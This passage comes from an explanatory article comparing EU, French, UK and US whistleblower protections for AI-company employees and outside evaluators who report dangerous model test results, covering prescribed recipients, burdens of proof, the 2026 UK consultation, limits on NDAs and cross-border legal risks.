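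She then only has to show that she made the reports and lost her job. If the company says it dismissed her for being careless with confidential files, it must prove that, and because of the immunity, it cannot count the disclosures she needed to make as carelessness. A French court can annul a retaliatory dismissal and order the company to take her back. The engineer who found the result in a shared folder would have the same rights, because the Directive has no equivalent of California's "covered employee".

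If a worker reports to the wrong French authority, that authority must forward the report to the right one and tell the worker it has done so. In California, a worker who makes a similar mistake could lose SB 53's protection.

### The UK: legal dangers count, but the recipient matters

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996, which applies in England, Scotland and Wales. The government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* gives three conditions for protection. The worker must reasonably believe that her report is in the public interest and that it shows a type of wrongdoing listed in the law, and she must make it to a suitable recipient.

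The list includes danger to the health or safety of any individual separately from breaches of legal obligations. So an engineer who warns his employer that a model could help someone poison a city's water has protection even if no law forbids releasing the model. There is no minimum number of deaths, and the engineer doesn't have to have a safety role.

The law requires that someone's health or safety has been, is being or is "likely" to be endangered. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about breaches of legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. An employer could cite this reading against an evaluator who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, though she could reply that a 10% risk itself endangers people. No tribunal is known to have decided this point in an AI case.

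#### Who can receive a report

Workers qualify for protection most easily when they report to their employer. They may also report to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator, that the government has listed to receive reports on particular subjects. For this they must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. Doyle Clayton's *Employment Law Guide 2026* notes that the law protects reports to the press or on social media only in limited circumstances.

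The list of prescribed persons has more than 90 entries, including the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data and Ofcom for communications. In 2025 the AI Security Institute wasn't on it. Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*, which summarises research for the government, found that the technology sector had no specific prescribed person, and that public administration, health and finance accounted for 96% of reports to prescribed persons. The government amended the list in 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026 Work package*, so a worker should check the current version before writing to anyone.

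The Health and Safety Executive may be the best fit for a report about a dangerous model, because its entry covers risks to the public from people's work. That wording is broad enough to include AI development, although the executive is better known for inspecting building sites and factories.

#### The evaluator in London

The London evaluator's report to her manager qualifies if the missing result shows a danger to people. If she then tells the AI Security Institute, she has to meet the stricter conditions for reports to anyone else, unless the institute has been added to the list since 2025. She must believe the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. She must also meet one of several further conditions, one of which is having already told her employer. The tribunal must also find that going to the institute was reasonable in all the circumstances. She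 would have a decent case, since the institute is a government body with expertise in testing models, but when she decides whether to report, she can't be sure the tribunal will agree.

Proving why the company dismissed her may be harder. Legal 500's *What The Government’s Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026) explains that the report must be the reason, or the principal reason, for an employee's dismissal. An evaluator chosen for redundancy partly because she complained would meet her side of the American contributing-factor test, but in London she loses if the tribunal decides that the job cuts were the main reason. (The test is easier for lesser punishments, such as a demotion, where it is enough that the report had a material influence.)

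In the UK, a dismissed whistleblower can bring a claim however long she has worked for her employer, and her compensation has no upper limit if she wins. She can also ask the tribunal to keep her salary going until it decides the case, but she must apply within seven days of her dismissal. For an engineer on a high salary, these payments could total more than £100,000, but a worker who spends her first week looking for a lawyer can easily miss the deadline.

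| | EU Directive | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful danger** | Not covered unless it defeats a rule's purpose; French law goes further | Covered if it endangers health or safety |
| **Outside evaluators** | Protected against the developer | Usually protected only against their own employer |
| **Job applicants** | Protected | Protected only in the National Health Service |
| **Internal reporting channel** | Compulsory from 50 workers | No general duty |
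| **Reason for a dismissal** | Employer must prove good grounds | Report must be the main reason |

The entry on job applicants reflects a Court of Appeal ruling that Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, called disappointing.

### What the UK government may change

On 12 October 2026 the UK government opened a consultation on whistleblowing law, which runs until 8 January 2027. Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) reports that the government is asking whether the law's list of wrongdoing adequately covers AI's risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. The list already largely covers public safety, so a new category would make more difference to someone who finds that a model could, for example, disrupt the country's payment systems without physically hurting anyone.

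The government also asks whether to drop the "substantially true" condition for reports to regulators. Dropping it would help AI workers, who often see one alarming result and can't tell what the company's other tests found. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026) describes a possible requirement for private employers with at least 50 staff to have proper reporting procedures, perhaps modelled on Ireland's version of the EU rules. Employees would get 14 days to apply for continued pay.

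Some campaigners want an independent Office of the Whistleblower to receive reports and direct them to the right body. The government's initial view is that this is unnecessary, and it prefers an AI-assisted tool to help workers find the right prescribed person. That tool would be of little use if the list of prescribed persons doesn't include the right body. Ministers could add the AI Security Institute by order, without a new act. The institute might object that companies would share less with its testers if it also received complaints from their staff. It still couldn't make a company answer those complaints, but the evaluator in London would know that she could safely report to people who understand her evidence.

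The consultation also covers rewards the Serious Fraud Office would pay to people in any country whose information about economic crime leads to a company's conviction or a deferred prosecution agreement, according to HCR Law's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026). An employee could be paid for exposing a developer that had defrauded its investors, but not for exposing a dangerous model.

#### Non-disclosure agreements

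British law already voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The new limits on non-disclosure agreements mostly serve a different purpose, which 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* describes as stopping employers from silencing people who experience or witness harassment at work. In late November 2026 the government brought these limits forward to January 2027. A separate change lets victims of crime speak to anyone.

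VWV's *NDA Restrictions In Harassment And Discrimination Cases Will Now Take Effect* (2026) explains that the workplace rules also cover discrimination and non-disparagement clauses, apply only to agreements made after the change, and still let employers protect commercially sensitive information. *UK to restrict use of NDAs to silence victims of sexual harassment* (AFP in Khaleej Times, 2026) suggests that existing agreements are covered too, but the government's statement refers to "new NDAs" between workers and employers, which supports VWV's account.

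The debate since then has been about who else the rules should protect. Bridget Phillipson, the women's minister, conceded that leaving out freelancers was "a gap", and the government has promised to set out its next steps in 2027. Extending the rules to freelancers would help a contract tester who was harassed at an AI company, but it wouldn't help her discuss a dangerous test result in public, because the rules don't cover AI safety.

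### When the employer and the evidence are in America

Many AI workers in Europe have American employers, and their contracts may specify Californian law. According to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Directive protects people whose working relationship is governed by EU law. That usually includes someone who works in Paris, because under EU rules, choosing foreign law in a contract can't remove the mandatory protection of the country where an employee normally works. British tribunals take a similar approach to people who ordinarily work in Great Britain. An evaluator who lives and works in San Francisco could probably send a report through the AI Office's tool, but she would normally have to rely on American law if her employer punished her for it.

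The missing test result may exist only on a server in California. The AI Office can demand it from the company but can't search the company's American offices. In the employment case, the distance is a bigger problem for the company than for the evaluator in Paris, because the company has to prove why it dismissed her and needs its own records to do so. The evaluator in London has more to prove. She could ask an American court to order the company to hand over evidence, which US law allows for use in foreign proceedings. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can do this even for a European Commission investigation, but that they are free to refuse.

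The most serious risk is a lawsuit in the United States. The Directive's immunity binds courts in the EU, but an American judge might not accept it as a defence if an employer's parent company sued an evaluator for revealing trade secrets. The American trade-secret immunity for confidential reports to officials doesn't mention foreign regulators. An evaluator in Paris who sends the AI Office a confidential test result could therefore act lawfully in France and still face a claim in California. Congress could fix this by adding foreign regulators to the immunity. Until it does, an evaluator would be wise to speak to a lawyer before sending the result.
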